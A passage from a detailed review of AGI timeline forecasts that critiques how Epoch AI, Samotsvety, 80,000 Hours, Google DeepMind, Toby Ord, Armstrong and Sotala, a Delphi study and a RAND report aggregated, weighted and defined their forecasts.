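|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 38% | 65% | 58% |
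| 2 | 0.42 | 26% | 46% | 59% |
| 3 | 0.83 | 41% | 69% | 58% |
| 4 | 0.40 | 25% | 44% | 56% |
| 5 | 0.14 | 16% | 33% | 59% |
| 6 | 0.68 | 35% | 62% | 54% |
| 7 | 0.49 | 28% | 49% | 57% |
| 8 | 0.46 | 28% | 49% | 57% |

For 2050, the model average ranges from 16% to 41%, while the judgement average stays between 54% and 59%. The judgement average is stable because the most heavily weighted forecasts nearly agree, so its stability is not evidence that it is accurate.

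The model average's median date is especially fragile. Three of the eight respondents would get a median in the 2060s or 2070s. The other five give less than a 50% chance by 2100, so their medians fall in the next century. Respondents 7 and 8 are only one percentage point short of 50%, however, and Epoch AI's fitted curves would probably put their medians before 2100. Averaging the two groups together gives the published date of 2089.

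Epoch AI said its team was split between people who weighted inside-view and outside-view models equally and people who preferred the inside view. That description leaves out respondent 5, who gave the outside-view models 79% of the weight. The published weights are also slightly off: they are 0.50 for biological anchors and 0.16 for phase transitions, but the eight answers average 0.52 and 0.14. Using the recalculated weights would raise the model average for 2050 by less than one point.

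In the printed figures for this century, the weights affect the model average more than the method of aggregation does, although Epoch AI thought the opposite. Combining the models by the geometric mean of odds would lower the figure for 2050 from 29% to 24% and leave the figure for 2100 at 51%. Changing the weights moves both figures much further. Epoch AI may still be right about later centuries, where the fitted curves differ greatly and the model average doesn't reach 90% until 3022.

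The choice of sources could have shifted the judgement average more than the staff's weights did. Samotsvety, with 40% of the weight, was the only small team of proven forecasters in the table. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports the views of another such group, 32 to 34 "superforecasters" with excellent forecasting records who took part in a 2022 tournament. Their median date for advanced AI was 2060, 17 years later than the one Epoch AI used for Samotsvety. Karnofsky's forecast has the same median as theirs, so his curve can roughly stand in for theirs. Replacing Samotsvety's forecast with Karnofsky's would lower the judgement average for 2050 from 57% to 51%.

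### Where the fitted curves distort the forecasts

Karnofsky's row shows the risk of fitting a curve to only two points. Epoch AI initially treated his "more than 10%" by 2036 as exactly 10%. After a reader objected that this would make the curve too low, Epoch dropped the 2036 figure and fitted the curve to his figures for 2060 and 2100.

The result is much too high in the early years. A gamma distribution that rises slowly from 50% to 67% over 40 years has to climb steeply at the start, so the fitted curve reaches 10% in 2024 and 24% in 2030, and it must be at about 30% or more by 2036. That doesn't strictly contradict "more than 10%", but he meant his dates to be slightly later than those of biological anchors, which gives only an 8% chance by 2030 in the same table.

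Epoch AI warned that this curve would miss important aspects of Karnofsky's beliefs, but still used it in the average. If his probability for 2030 were 7%, just below the biological anchors figure, the judgement average for that year would fall by about three percentage points.

Samotsvety's forecast changed in the other direction, at the late end of the curve. The group's own average for 2100 was 81%, but Epoch AI's table has 89%, probably because a gamma distribution always approaches 100%. Two of the eight forecasters thought the chance that AGI would ever arrive was only 80–90%, because a catastrophe might come first, and no gamma curve can represent that belief. Replacing the 89% with 82%, which the group obtained with the geometric mean of odds, would reduce the judgement average for 2100 from 88% to 85%.

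### Samotsvety's revised forecast

Samotsvety (2022) was the newest of the judgements and had the most weight. Published in September 2022, it gave a 32% chance of AGI within 20 years and a 73% chance by 2100, based on answers from 11 forecasters. For each question, it removed the highest and lowest answers and took the geometric mean of the odds of the rest. The individual answers for the next 20 years ranged from 10% to 70%.

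Epoch AI asked Samotsvety for an update, and the group met on 21 January 2023, four days after the review's first publication date. Eight members submitted forecasts. Their average probability of AGI was 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100, and their average median date was 2041. The group's earlier forecast gave a 32% chance of AGI by late 2042. Samotsvety described its old figures as "a bit lower" than the new ones, but they were considerably lower for the next two decades.

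Epoch AI replaced the old figures with its own fit to the eight new forecasts, which is why its table has slightly different numbers and a median of 2043. This raised the judgement average substantially. The old forecast had no figure for 2050, but a straight line between its two published probabilities gives about 38%. With that figure and the same weights, the average for 2050 would have been about 48% instead of 57%, and the median would have fallen after 2050. The average for 2100 would have been 82% instead of 88%.

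Samotsvety said it revised its forecast because its members had spent more time on the question and on using the latest AI systems, and had seen other people build new applications with them. The group as a whole had also moved towards thinking about AI progress year by year, including the chance of a slowdown or a war over Taiwan, though some members still gave substantial weight to semi-informative priors and Laplace's law. It thought AGI by 2030 would be roughly 20% more likely without trouble between China and Taiwan.

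The definition of AGI also changed, though Samotsvety did not list this among its reasons for the new date. In September, AGI meant AI that transforms the world as profoundly as cheap AI able to replace all human labour would. In January, it meant a system that passes the adversarial Turing test, in which at least half of the judges must rate it as more human than at least a third of the human participants. A machine could pass before it had transformed the world, which would make the new date earlier. But Samotsvety also thought that judges might still be able to expose an AI long after it had become very capable and economically valuable, which would make the date later. It told its forecasters to follow the spirit of the definition, so the effect of the new wording cannot be separated from the change of opinion.

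All eight members of Epoch AI's staff gave Samotsvety's forecast a weight of at least 0.24 because they knew the group and trusted its ability. That trust was reasonable, but Samotsvety noted that its track record came mostly from questions about geopolitics and technology that were settled within 12 months, and that members who considered AI important might have been more likely to take part. One of the eight forecasts has the same median date (2060) and the same probability for 2100 (67%) as Karnofsky's, so the two sources may not be fully independent.

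Epoch AI's staff trusted Samotsvety more than the leader of the group's September exercise did, at least judging by how he ranked forecasts on a related question, the risk from AI. He put individuals with good judgement who had studied the subject at length, such as Cotra, above Samotsvety's combined forecast. Epoch's staff gave Samotsvety a weight of 0.40 and Cotra 0.17. He gave little weight to Metaculus, whose users have an incentive to make shallow forecasts on many questions, or to surveys of AI researchers. The staff agreed with him about the survey and gave it the lowest of their five weights.

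### The update that did not follow

Epoch AI wrote that it hoped to revisit the review and add any significant new models or forecasts, and that sentence was still on the page in August 2026. Apart from adding new Samotsvety figures and correcting Karnofsky's curve, it does not seem to have done so. No new edition was among the recent work listed on its timelines topic page, *The future of AI*, in July 2026, or on its *Publications* page in November.

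Updating the model average would require new forecasts and a new decision about how much weight to give the outside-view models. Correcting the growth of computation in Cotra's biological anchors model would make its dates much earlier. But with the published weights, even a 100% chance by 2050 from that model would raise the average for that year only to about 55%, because the outside-view models hold almost all the remaining weight and none of them gives more than an 11% chance by then.

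Epoch AI has since published its researchers' disagreements without averaging them. In *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, a podcast recorded in 2025, Erdil, who had by then worked at Epoch AI, and Matthew Barnett compared their median dates for economic growth above 5% a year, sustained for a couple of years. Erdil's median was about 35 years away, and Barnett's was 10 to 15. Barnett said his dates were usually among the earliest in internal forecasting exercises, but neither gave a combined result for the staff.

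In November 2023 Erdil expected AI able to do any remote job in about 40 years. By the time of the podcast he said 30, mainly because AI companies' revenue had grown faster than he had predicted. He recalled that before he knew much about AI, he had relied on the outside view and might have put growth of 30% a year about 200 years away. His phase-transitions essay, with a median of around seven more doublings, or 140 years, still has 16% of the weight in Epoch AI's model average.

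## Reviews that report a range instead of an average, 2023 to 2025

Epoch AI calculated two averages but did not combine them. The next four reviews, from February 2023 to April 2025, did not average the forecasts. They presented them side by side, explained why each might be wrong, and described the overall picture in words.

Reporting a range avoids giving a date that looks more exact than the evidence allows. But readers can't see how much weight each forecast received, so they have to test the conclusion by asking what would have changed it.

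### Our World in Data, February 2023

Max Roser, founder of the research and data website Our World in Data, wrote *AI timelines: What do experts in artificial intelligence expect for the future?* in November 2022 and published it on 7 February 2023. The review covers surveys of AI researchers from 2018, 2019 and 2022, the Metaculus forecast, and Cotra's biological anchors. By Roser's count, it shows the views of 1,128 people: 812 surveyed experts, 315 Metaculus forecasters and Cotra. Each expert has a separate line in the charts, so readers can see how much the experts disagree, which a median alone would not show.

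Roser cautioned against treating the surveys as reliable, pointing out that Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for 50 years, and the two flew two years later. He concluded only that experts disagree widely and that most people who study the question see an even chance of transformative AI within 50 years, or by about 2072.

The second conclusion holds when the format of the question changes. In the 2019 survey, the 50% date was 2050 among researchers who named a year for each probability and 2070 among those who gave probabilities for fixed years. But the conclusion does not hold when the question is about occupations instead of tasks. In the 2016 survey, the 50% date for full automation of labour was 2138. Roser reported that date in an appendix and left it off the chart, which therefore shows much more agreement than there was in the surveys.

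### Convergence Analysis, 2024

Zershaaneh Qureshi reviewed a wider range of sources in 2024 for Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies scenarios for AI's future. She included surveys, forecasting sites, polls of the public, statements by well-known individuals, and two models. The models were biological anchors and Epoch AI's Direct Approach, which was published after Epoch AI's own review.

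The Direct Approach starts from the idea that an AI could replace scientists if nobody could tell its papers from theirs. A judge trying to work out whether a person or a machine wrote a text needs to read more of it when the machine is better. Epoch AI used a published scaling law, a formula for how language models improve with more training computation, to estimate how much computation would force the judge to read a whole paper's worth of text. It adjusted for human judges needing more text than a perfect judge, then projected when developers could afford that much computation. This gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2033. Epoch AI had little confidence in these figures, partly because the same scaling law wrongly implies that a perfect judge could identify existing models after a few words.

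Qureshi weighted her sources unequally but described the weights only in words. For example, she gave little weight to the survey answers on full automation of labour, because she suspected that "automation" made people think about adoption. Her first list of individuals leaned towards early dates, so she looked for sceptics. She found Robin Hanson, who expected human-level AI to take more than a century, and the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, who disputed early dates but named none of their own.

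She concluded that most recent median forecasts fell 10 to 40 years ahead, roughly 2034 to 2064, and that this justified serious preparation for the early part of the range. The range leaves out LeCun and Mitchell because neither gave a date. If sceptics are less willing than others to name a date, any range built this way will be too early.

Qureshi also doubted that agreement among forecasters meant much. More than a third of the median dates she collected were 20 to 40 years away at the time of the forecast. That fits "Platt's law", the observation that for decades people have predicted advanced AI in about 30 years. Her practical advice depends less on the range. She argued that even very uncertain readers should give early scenarios extra weight because those leave the least time to prepare, an argument that would also work with a range of 10 to 100 years.

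### 80,000 Hours, March 2025

80,000 Hours is a non-profit that advises people on using their careers to do good. Its co-founder Benjamin Todd wrote the organization's *Shrinking AGI timelines* in March 2025 as background for a longer article on when AGI might arrive. He thinks nobody is an expert on that question and that there are only groups with different weaknesses. He compared the dates by which five of these groups gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving.

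| Group | 25% date | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company leaders, January 2025 | 2026 | Know most about the next systems; most accurate about recent progress | Self-selected optimists with reasons to hype; no forecasting expertise; too optimistic in the past; unclear definition |
| Published AI researchers, 2023 | About 2032 | Understand the technology; less selection bias | No forecasting expertise; some answers inconsistent or already wrong; would probably give earlier dates by 2025 |
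| Metaculus, January 2025 | 2027 | Good at near-term forecasting; interested in AI | Apparently selected for that interest; near-term skill may not carry over |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2047 | Good at near-term forecasting | Know less about AI; some forecasts already wrong; answered before the 2023 boom; near-term skill may not carry over |
| Samotsvety, 2023 | About 2029 | Extremely good forecasting record; know more about AI | Near-term skill may not carry over; more strongly selected for thinking AI important |

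Todd thought progress would probably be slower than the company leaders expected, but perhaps by only a few years. He was sceptical of the researchers' specific numbers, and took their survey mainly as evidence that a significant fraction of the field considered something like AGI a realistic near-term possibility.

A 25% date is useful to a reader who wants to know how soon to be ready, but it makes every group's forecast look earlier than its median would. The medians were 2047 for the researchers, 2031 for Metaculus, 2060 for the superforecasters and 2041 for Samotsvety. Three of the 25% dates are estimates, not published forecasts. Todd inferred Samotsvety's from its probability for 2030. He reports the company leaders' prediction as AGI in two to five years, without a probability. The superforecasters gave dates for 5%, 50% and 95%, so their 25% date must be an interpolation. A straight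 line between their 5% date of 2035 and their median of 2060 gives 2046, close to the 2047 in Todd's table and the 2048 in his text.

Todd put some weight on every group and concluded that AGI before 2030 is a realistic possibility, though many experts expect it much later. Expert opinion, he wrote, "can neither rule out nor rule in AGI soon". He thought this was enough to act on, just as a sensible passenger would heed the warning if 30% of experts said an aeroplane would explode and 70% said it wouldn't. The comparison shows why a minority view can matter, but skipping a flight is easy and preparing for AGI may be very expensive, so how much to spend still depends on how likely AGI is to arrive soon.

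### What Metaculus counts as AGI

The Metaculus forecast in Todd's table answers the question *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, which opened in August 2020. Its criteria also appear in a copy on Manifold, a prediction market. A single system must be able to do all of the following:

- pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which the participants can exchange text, images and audio;
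- control a robot that assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, from written instructions;
- score at least 75% on every subject, and 90% on average, in a large question-answering test by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues;
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a test called APPS at the first attempt.

One demonstration each of the Turing test and the assembly is enough. The question can also close based on a credible statement by the developers, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts he chooses.

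Todd found the definition too strict because it requires robotics, which lags behind other parts of AI. Software might do remote office work or help with research long before it could assemble the car. Todd also found the definition too loose because it doesn't test whether a system can pursue a goal over a long period or produce new scientific ideas. A system could therefore meet all four conditions and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

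These flaws push the date in opposite directions, and nobody can correct for them without knowing which has the larger effect. The date also depends on whichever condition AI meets last. If a forecaster expects software to pass the other three tests in 2027 and a robot to build the car in 2032, her answer is 2032, even if she thinks AI will transform office work in 2028. The system must be more than a bundle of separate programs, but the wording still allows a developer to train it specifically for these four tests.

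Todd's table shows only the 25% date, so it also leaves out how uncertain the Metaculus forecasters were. In early 2025 their quartiles were October 2026, April 2030 and April 2038, which means they saw a one-in-four chance that the system would arrive after April 2038. In December 2026 the Metaculus estimate was 15 April 2030, from about 1,900 forecasters.

### The other two groups of forecasters

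The superforecasters and Samotsvety each used their own definition, although Todd's table lists both as using the "same definition" as Metaculus. Samotsvety's definition required only passing its version of the adversarial Turing test.

The superforecasters' date comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran for four months in 2022. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* lists criteria that resemble the Metaculus ones, except that they replace building a model car with learning the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play. The institute considers this a lower bar than the Metaculus definition. The superforecasters' 25% date is 20 years later than the Metaculus users' even though their milestone is easier, so the two groups disagree more than Todd's table suggests.

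The tournament had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various risks, though only some of them answered each question. They worked in teams, saw one another's arguments and revised their forecasts in four stages. Nobody can check a forecast about 2060 for decades, so the organisers rewarded people partly for predicting what other participants would say. The superforecasters' median dates moved closer together during the tournament, while those of the nine AI experts moved further apart. The superforecasters may have converged because they learned from one another, or because they were rewarded for predicting the group's answers, which could produce agreement without improving accuracy.

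The superforecasters who favoured late dates argued that scaling might stop working, training data might run out, and war, regulation or an economic downturn might slow the field. Those who favoured earlier dates pointed to recent progress and the chance of an arms race. The AI experts' median date was 2046, compared with 2060 for the superforecasters.

How late the superforecasters seem depends heavily on which of their answers a reviewer uses.

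| What the superforecasters forecast | Median answer |
|---|---|
| An AI that meets the tournament's four criteria | 50% by 2060 |
| The philosopher Nick Bostrom saying that AGI exists | 1% by 2030, 21% by 2050, 75% by 2100 |
| Cheap AI that can replace all human labour, or an equally large transformation | 13% by 2070 |
| World output growing by more than 15% in a year (as a definition of transformative AI) | 3.8% by 2070 |

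The last two answers come from a survey held after the tournament, and the survey offered no reward for accuracy. The group's 25% date would have been about 2054 instead of 2047 with the Bostrom question, and after 2070 with either of the last two. Todd used the answer that gives the earliest date, though it was also the closest to the Metaculus question. The survey answers may not deserve much trust, because superforecasters gave only a 3% chance of 15% growth by 2100, which is lower than their figure for 2070 even though the later deadline allows 30 more years.

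Todd had good reason to discount the superforecasters' views on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute later checked the tournament's short-term forecasts in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to four advances in AI that then happened, against 24.6% for the AI experts. The age of their forecasts is a weaker reason to discount them. In the Forecasting Research Institute panel of spring 2026, long after ChatGPT's release, the median superforecaster still did not expect AI to outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation until 2047. That milestone is demanding, but the answer suggests that the tournament's early date doesn't fully explain why many superforecasters gave late forecasts.

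The researchers' row in Todd's table depends just as much on which question is used. In the 2023 survey, the median researcher gave AI a 5% chance of being able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033 and a 10% chance by 2043. On that question, the chance would reach 25% after 2043 instead of in about 2032.

### What Todd's weights could hide

Todd's conclusion is about AGI before 2030, so a fairer test uses each group's probability for 2030. Samotsvety published a probability of 31% (Todd gives about 28%). The superforecasters' probability must be below 5%, since they gave a 5% chance of AGI by 2035. Linear interpolation between the published dates gives about 19% for the researchers and 44% for Metaculus. The company leaders gave no probabilities.

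| Groups a reader trusts | Average chance of AGI by 2030 |
|---|---|
| All four, equally | About 24% |
| All except the superforecasters, who know less about AI | About 31% |
| Only the researchers and superforecasters, who are less selected for interest in AI | About 11% |
| Only the superforecasters | Below 5% |

Each of the first three choices follows from a weakness Todd identified or from a wish to ignore none of the groups, and all three fit his conclusion. Only a reader who trusted the superforecasters almost exclusively would reject it. The conclusion is robust because it excludes so little. It answers someone who calls AGI by 2030 science fiction, but one reader could come away with 11% and another with 31%, and both could believe they agreed with Todd.

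Todd preferred to forecast from the details of AI progress, which he did in the longer article. He used the five groups to check whether experts ruled out his result.

### Google DeepMind, April 2025

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) reviewed timelines to decide what kind of safety research Google DeepMind should do. They were interested in "Exceptional AGI", a system that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They listed forecasts from 1970 onwards, cited the reviews by AI Impacts and Epoch AI, and concluded that timelines are very uncertain but that such a system could plausibly exist by 2030.

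The forecasts that Shah and colleagues listed give only modest support to the early date. The medians from recent models and surveys range from 2040 to 2061. The most direct support is Cotra's 2022 forecast of a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030. Shah and colleagues instead singled out a Metaculus forecast of an 80% chance that an AI would pass a particular Turing test by 2029. Three judges each interview the AI and three people for two hours apiece, and the AI passes if it fools at least two judges. This is a hard test of conversation, but an AI could pass it without matching the top 1% of adults at engineering or law.

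The paper has better evidence than its list of forecasts. The computation used in the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year, and an analysis of power, chips, data and processing delays found that this growth could continue to 2030. A training run that year could then use about 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4's did. This does not show that such a run would produce Exceptional AGI, but it supports the paper's view that this is "plausible", and it does not depend on anyone's predicted date.

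Shah and colleagues used the conclusion to justify an "anytime" approach to safety, which favours measures that developers can quickly add to existing systems. They left out foundational research that might take many years. A developer needs some measures ready whether the chance of AGI by 2030 is 5% or 50%, so "plausible" is enough to justify preparing them. But how much of a research budget should go to slower work depends on the probability, and the paper doesn't give one. Most of that work would finish in time if the chance were 5%, but much of it might not if the chance were 50%.

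### Planning with a range or a number

The fullest case for planning on a wide range of dates is *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord. He argues that people should stop debating whether timelines are short or long and spread their probability over many years. Well-informed people disagree so much that holding a narrow range means assuming most of them are wrong, and many of them are very uncertain themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo, known for predicting early dates, had a median of 2030 for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but his 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away.

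Ord thinks a single year misleads people even when the forecast behind it is sound. If Kokotajlo said "four years", most listeners would hear "three to five", and when the year passed without incident, they would conclude that he had been wrong. The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, still named a single year, 2027, in the full title of its November 2026 update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

A single date can also lead to bad plans. Ord divided Kokotajlo's forecast by American presidential terms, which gave a 28% chance of arrival in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that, and 24% later. A government that prepared only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong one. It would be better to hedge against early arrival while starting projects, such as building new research fields, that take years to produce results.

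The argument against reporting a range is that a planner eventually has to choose, and a range gives no rule for choosing. Ord recognises part of this problem. He expects some ministers to hear that many dates are credible and then pick the one that suits them, like a mayor who is told the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting and carries on as if it won't.

Ord's own example of a good decision depends on the probability he assigns to transformative AI arriving soon. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect, and he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at 20%, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. That makes it a better choice than a quick project that is worth 60% as much and would certainly finish in time. The quick project becomes the better choice if the probability exceeds 40%. The December 2026 Metaculus median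 of April 2030 implies more than a 50% chance within five years, so a writer who used that forecast would choose the quick project, if AGI as Metaculus defines it would make the book useless.

This choice depends on the probability that transformative AI arrives before the work produces benefits, and a different project would need the probability for a different year. A median date can't supply all of these probabilities, which supports Ord's objection to summarizing a forecast as a single year. A broad distribution can, but only if someone has decided how much probability to put on each date. Ord suggests that mixing the distributions of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil would be a reasonable approach for planners. This means taking a weighted linear average, as Epoch AI did to combine its models. Planning with a broad distribution therefore requires a choice of weights, which Todd left open, as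 did Shah and colleagues.

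## Reviews by academics and policy researchers

AI Impacts, Open Philanthropy and Epoch AI mainly asked what dates the forecasts gave, while researchers writing for journals and policy institutes more often asked whether the forecasting methods work. Because nobody can score a forecast of AGI before AGI exists, these researchers looked at how older predictions had turned out, what psychologists know about expert judgement, and how well people forecast smaller advances.

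### Experts and non-experts

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed MIRI's collection of predictions before AI Impacts edited it. Of its 257 entries, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to one year. He took the midpoint of any range and did not adjust predictions of something slightly weaker or stronger than human-level AI.

They expected the predictions to be poor. Psychologists had found that experts do well at tasks that are repetitive, can be split into smaller problems, and give quick feedback. Predicting AGI has hardly any of these features. The only clear advantage they saw was that people expect some errors.

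Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished progress by "grind", or predictable hard work, from progress by insight, which is much harder to predict. Their example of the second was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Mathematicians seldom tried to predict when someone would prove it, and its age suggested only that a proof was probably not close. Forecasters who predicted AGI from hardware trends alone assumed that it required only grind, and they often didn't justify that assumption.

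The data seemed to confirm their low expectations. Predictions were often 50 years apart, so most had to be wrong. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34%) placed AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 others (39%). The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. They concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past failed predictions.

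Neither comparison measures accuracy. Two groups can give similar dates because both are guessing or because both understand the field. The comparison with failed predictions is also flawed because it excludes almost all long-range forecasts, whoever made them. A prediction could count as a failure only if its date had passed by 2012. Armstrong and Sotala themselves called the cluster "weak evidence" that experts favour dates about 20 years away.

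### A mislabelled column

The comparison between experts and non-experts also contained a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the published spreadsheet did not record who was an expert. It had a column for "expert authority", one of eight labels for how someone had reached a prediction. An AI researcher who gave a detailed argument could therefore count as a non-expert, while an outsider who relied on experts could count as an expert. The label was applied to 62 entries and not to the other 33, matching the paper's two groups. Five people, including Kurzweil and Moravec, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error.

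Armstrong then counted again, using AI Impacts' edited data and its four groups.

| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| *All* | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look different, but the numbers are very small. The percentages fit groups of 13, 22, 15 and 8. If those sizes are right, the first column reflects the views of seven AGI researchers and six other AI researchers. Armstrong still saw a tendency to predict dates 10 to 25 years away in every group except "others". The tendency is weaker than in the first count, where 36% of all predictions fell within a ten-year band. In the second, the same share fell within a 15-year band. Neither count shows whether forecasters keep naming dates the same distance away as time passes.

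The correction doesn't affect the strongest part of the paper. Predictions that disagree by decades can't all be accurate, so readers should be much less certain than most of the forecasters were.

This was academic work, but Armstrong and Sotala were insiders. Armstrong worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, Nick Bostrom's research group at Oxford, and Sotala worked at MIRI, which had built the database. Both organisations had close links to effective altruism. The two authors thanked Bostrom, Muehlhauser and members of LessWrong, an online community concerned with reasoning and AI risk.

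### Five famous predictions

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) repeated the mistaken comparison two years before Grace corrected it, and added five case studies. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, written by McCarthy, Minsky and two other scientists, was wildly inaccurate, though it would have seemed the most reliable estimate available at the time. Dreyfus predicted the field's difficulties far better, although he was an outsider. Kurzweil's predictions did surprisingly well when volunteers scored them, but his own scoring was very inaccurate.

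Armstrong and colleagues concluded that it is very hard to know in advance which predictors to trust. Their five cases, chosen for their fame, show that credentials can mislead, but not how often. They also concluded that models beat expert judgement, but later timelines offer little support for this. For example, Cotra's model now looks less accurate than the personal forecast she made two years after it.

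Their most useful tool was a test for models that extend a historical pattern, which involves imagining that history had gone slightly differently and checking whether the model would still have held. Hanson's theory of economic phases, which Erdil adapted for the phase-transitions model in Epoch AI's review, does badly. The industrial revolution could plausibly have started in ancient Greece, or much later if Europe had lacked coal, and either change would have altered the pattern that Hanson extends. Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, does better, because it is hard to imagine modern civilisation continuing without it, except perhaps if there were no free markets. The objection to Hanson's theory is less serious for Erdil's model, which treats the end of each phase as random, but a different history would still have changed his result.

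### The 2020 Delphi study

*Forecasting AI Progress*, a research agenda by Ross Gruetzemacher and four co-authors, states that as of 2020 nobody had published an objective overview of research on forecasting AI. To decide what the field should study, they used the Delphi technique, in which experts answer questions separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and respond again. The 2022 paper on the 2019 survey has the same main title.

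Gruetzemacher and colleagues invited 32 people with experience in economics, technology forecasting, AI forecasting or related planning methods. Fifteen answered four open questions. Five of them were academics, four were from industry, four were from non-profits and two were from governments. Gruetzemacher and colleagues merged the answers into lists of research questions and methods and invited anonymous comments. Twelve of the 15 then rated the items from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility.

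In practice this was closer to a small survey than to a full Delphi. The discussion stage produced two minor comments, and participants had no later round in which to revise their ratings. They could skip items, so only 2 to 11 people rated each one.

The experts rated how to validate forecasts of AI progress as the most important question, with a score of 4.62. But they gave a closely related question, how effective long-term forecasting can be, one of the lowest scores for feasibility, 2.13.

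They were less interested in timelines. They rated the implications of timelines 3.68 for importance, below the average of 3.83. They gave 3.00 to finding a "minimum viable timeline" for decision-makers, such as the date by which strong AI has a 10% chance of arriving, although Karnofsky built his 2016 review around a very similar figure. One reason to doubt the value of timelines, according to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, is that they often predict abstract, poorly defined events such as HLMI.

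| Method | Importance | Feasibility | People rating importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrids of statistics and judgement | 4.52 | 3.78 | 6 |
| Choosing clear forecasting targets | 4.29 | 3.67 | 7 |
| Combining measures to compare AI with people | 4.20 | 3.60 | 5 |
| In-depth analysis of specific questions | 4.19 | 4.17 | 8 |
| Extrapolating trends | 4.07 | 4.40 | 6 |
| Literature review | 3.88 | 4.43 | 8 |
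| Delphi | 3.69 | 4.29 | 7 |
| Combining expert opinions | 3.34 | 4.24 | 7 |
| Prediction markets | 3.18 | 3.71 | 8 |
| Forecasting tournaments | 2.99 | 3.93 | 8 |

With so few ratings, the difference in rated importance between hybrid methods and extrapolation may be due to chance, since it is about as large as its standard error. The difference between hybrid methods and tournaments is nearly three times its standard error, so it probably reflects a real preference for hybrid methods. That preference is awkward for later reviews, which took much of their evidence from forecasting sites, tournaments and pooled expert opinion. It is also surprising, because five of the 15 participants had helped to develop forecasting platforms, though some of those five may not have given ratings.

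The case for extrapolation included a 1995 forecast by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and correctly predicted that one would overtake the world champion in 1997. However, AGI has no widely accepted numerical rating like the one used in chess.

Gruetzemacher and his co-authors worked at universities in the United States, Europe and Israel, but they had some ties to the network that produced the other reviews. They acknowledged the AI Safety Research Program and thanked Tamay Besiroglu, later a co-author of Epoch AI's Direct Approach. Gruetzemacher also led the 2018 survey in AI Impacts' table, which collected new forecasts from AI conference participants about machines displacing human labour.

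### RAND's review and its machine-written draft

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), is a much longer review from RAND, an American non-profit that does research for policymakers. It covers expert surveys, forecasting sites, models based on computing power, and extrapolations of trends in AI. Sarma and colleagues wrote mainly for American decision-makers and largely assumed that investment and progress would continue.

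They state that their work is not a systematic review, in which researchers search the literature by fixed rules and account for everything they find. They chose sources from their own knowledge of the field, partly because most of the influential work appears on blogs, forums and forecasting sites, which academic indexes don't cover. Journals do contain some related reviews. One they cite, by Ido Alon and colleagues in 2025, covered 13 Delphi studies of AI's future, including studies of health care and manufacturing.

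Language models wrote most of the text. Between October and December 2025, the lead researcher supplied outlines, and GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and later Claude Opus 4.5 wrote drafts. Over dozens of exchanges, the researchers found and corrected wrong dates, misattributed quotations and references to nonexistent papers. Each author then independently checked every reference. Sarma and colleagues were confident that any remaining errors did not materially affect their conclusions.

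Several errors did remain.

| Subject | Account in the RAND review | What the original work contains |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI in the 2023 survey | Machines that can do most professions as well as a typical human | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers |
| Semi-informative priors | Central estimates from mid-century to as early as the 2030s | A 20% chance by 2100, so no median this century |
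| Brain emulation | A 50% date of 2064 from a 2008 roadmap | A median of 2064 from Sandberg's 2014 model, excluding runs that never succeeded |
| Experts and non-experts | Indistinguishable predictions | A spreadsheet error, which Grace corrected in 2016 |

It is unclear whether a model or a person introduced these mistakes, but checking that a reference exists would not catch them. The first two make forecasters appear closer to agreement than they are. The looser definition of HLMI makes the 69-year gap between forecasts for HLMI and full automation look like the result of asking about a much harder milestone. The second error moves Davidson's outside-view model closer to the inside-view models, although the gap between them was the largest disagreement in Epoch AI's review.

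The four authors' biographies describe work on national security, intelligence and emerging technology, and none mentions an effective-altruist organisation. Their evidence is less independent of that movement. They rely heavily on work from Open Philanthropy, Epoch AI and 80,000 Hours, and they thank Cotra, Kokotajlo and the sceptic Arvind Narayanan for feedback. Their research center receives money from philanthropic supporters. They discuss institutional independence mainly in connection with AI companies' influence over benchmarks.

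### Capability, deployment and social transformation

The most useful idea in the RAND review is a distinction between three events that forecasters often combine:

- an AI system with the relevant capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it;
- people deploy it widely in products and workplaces;
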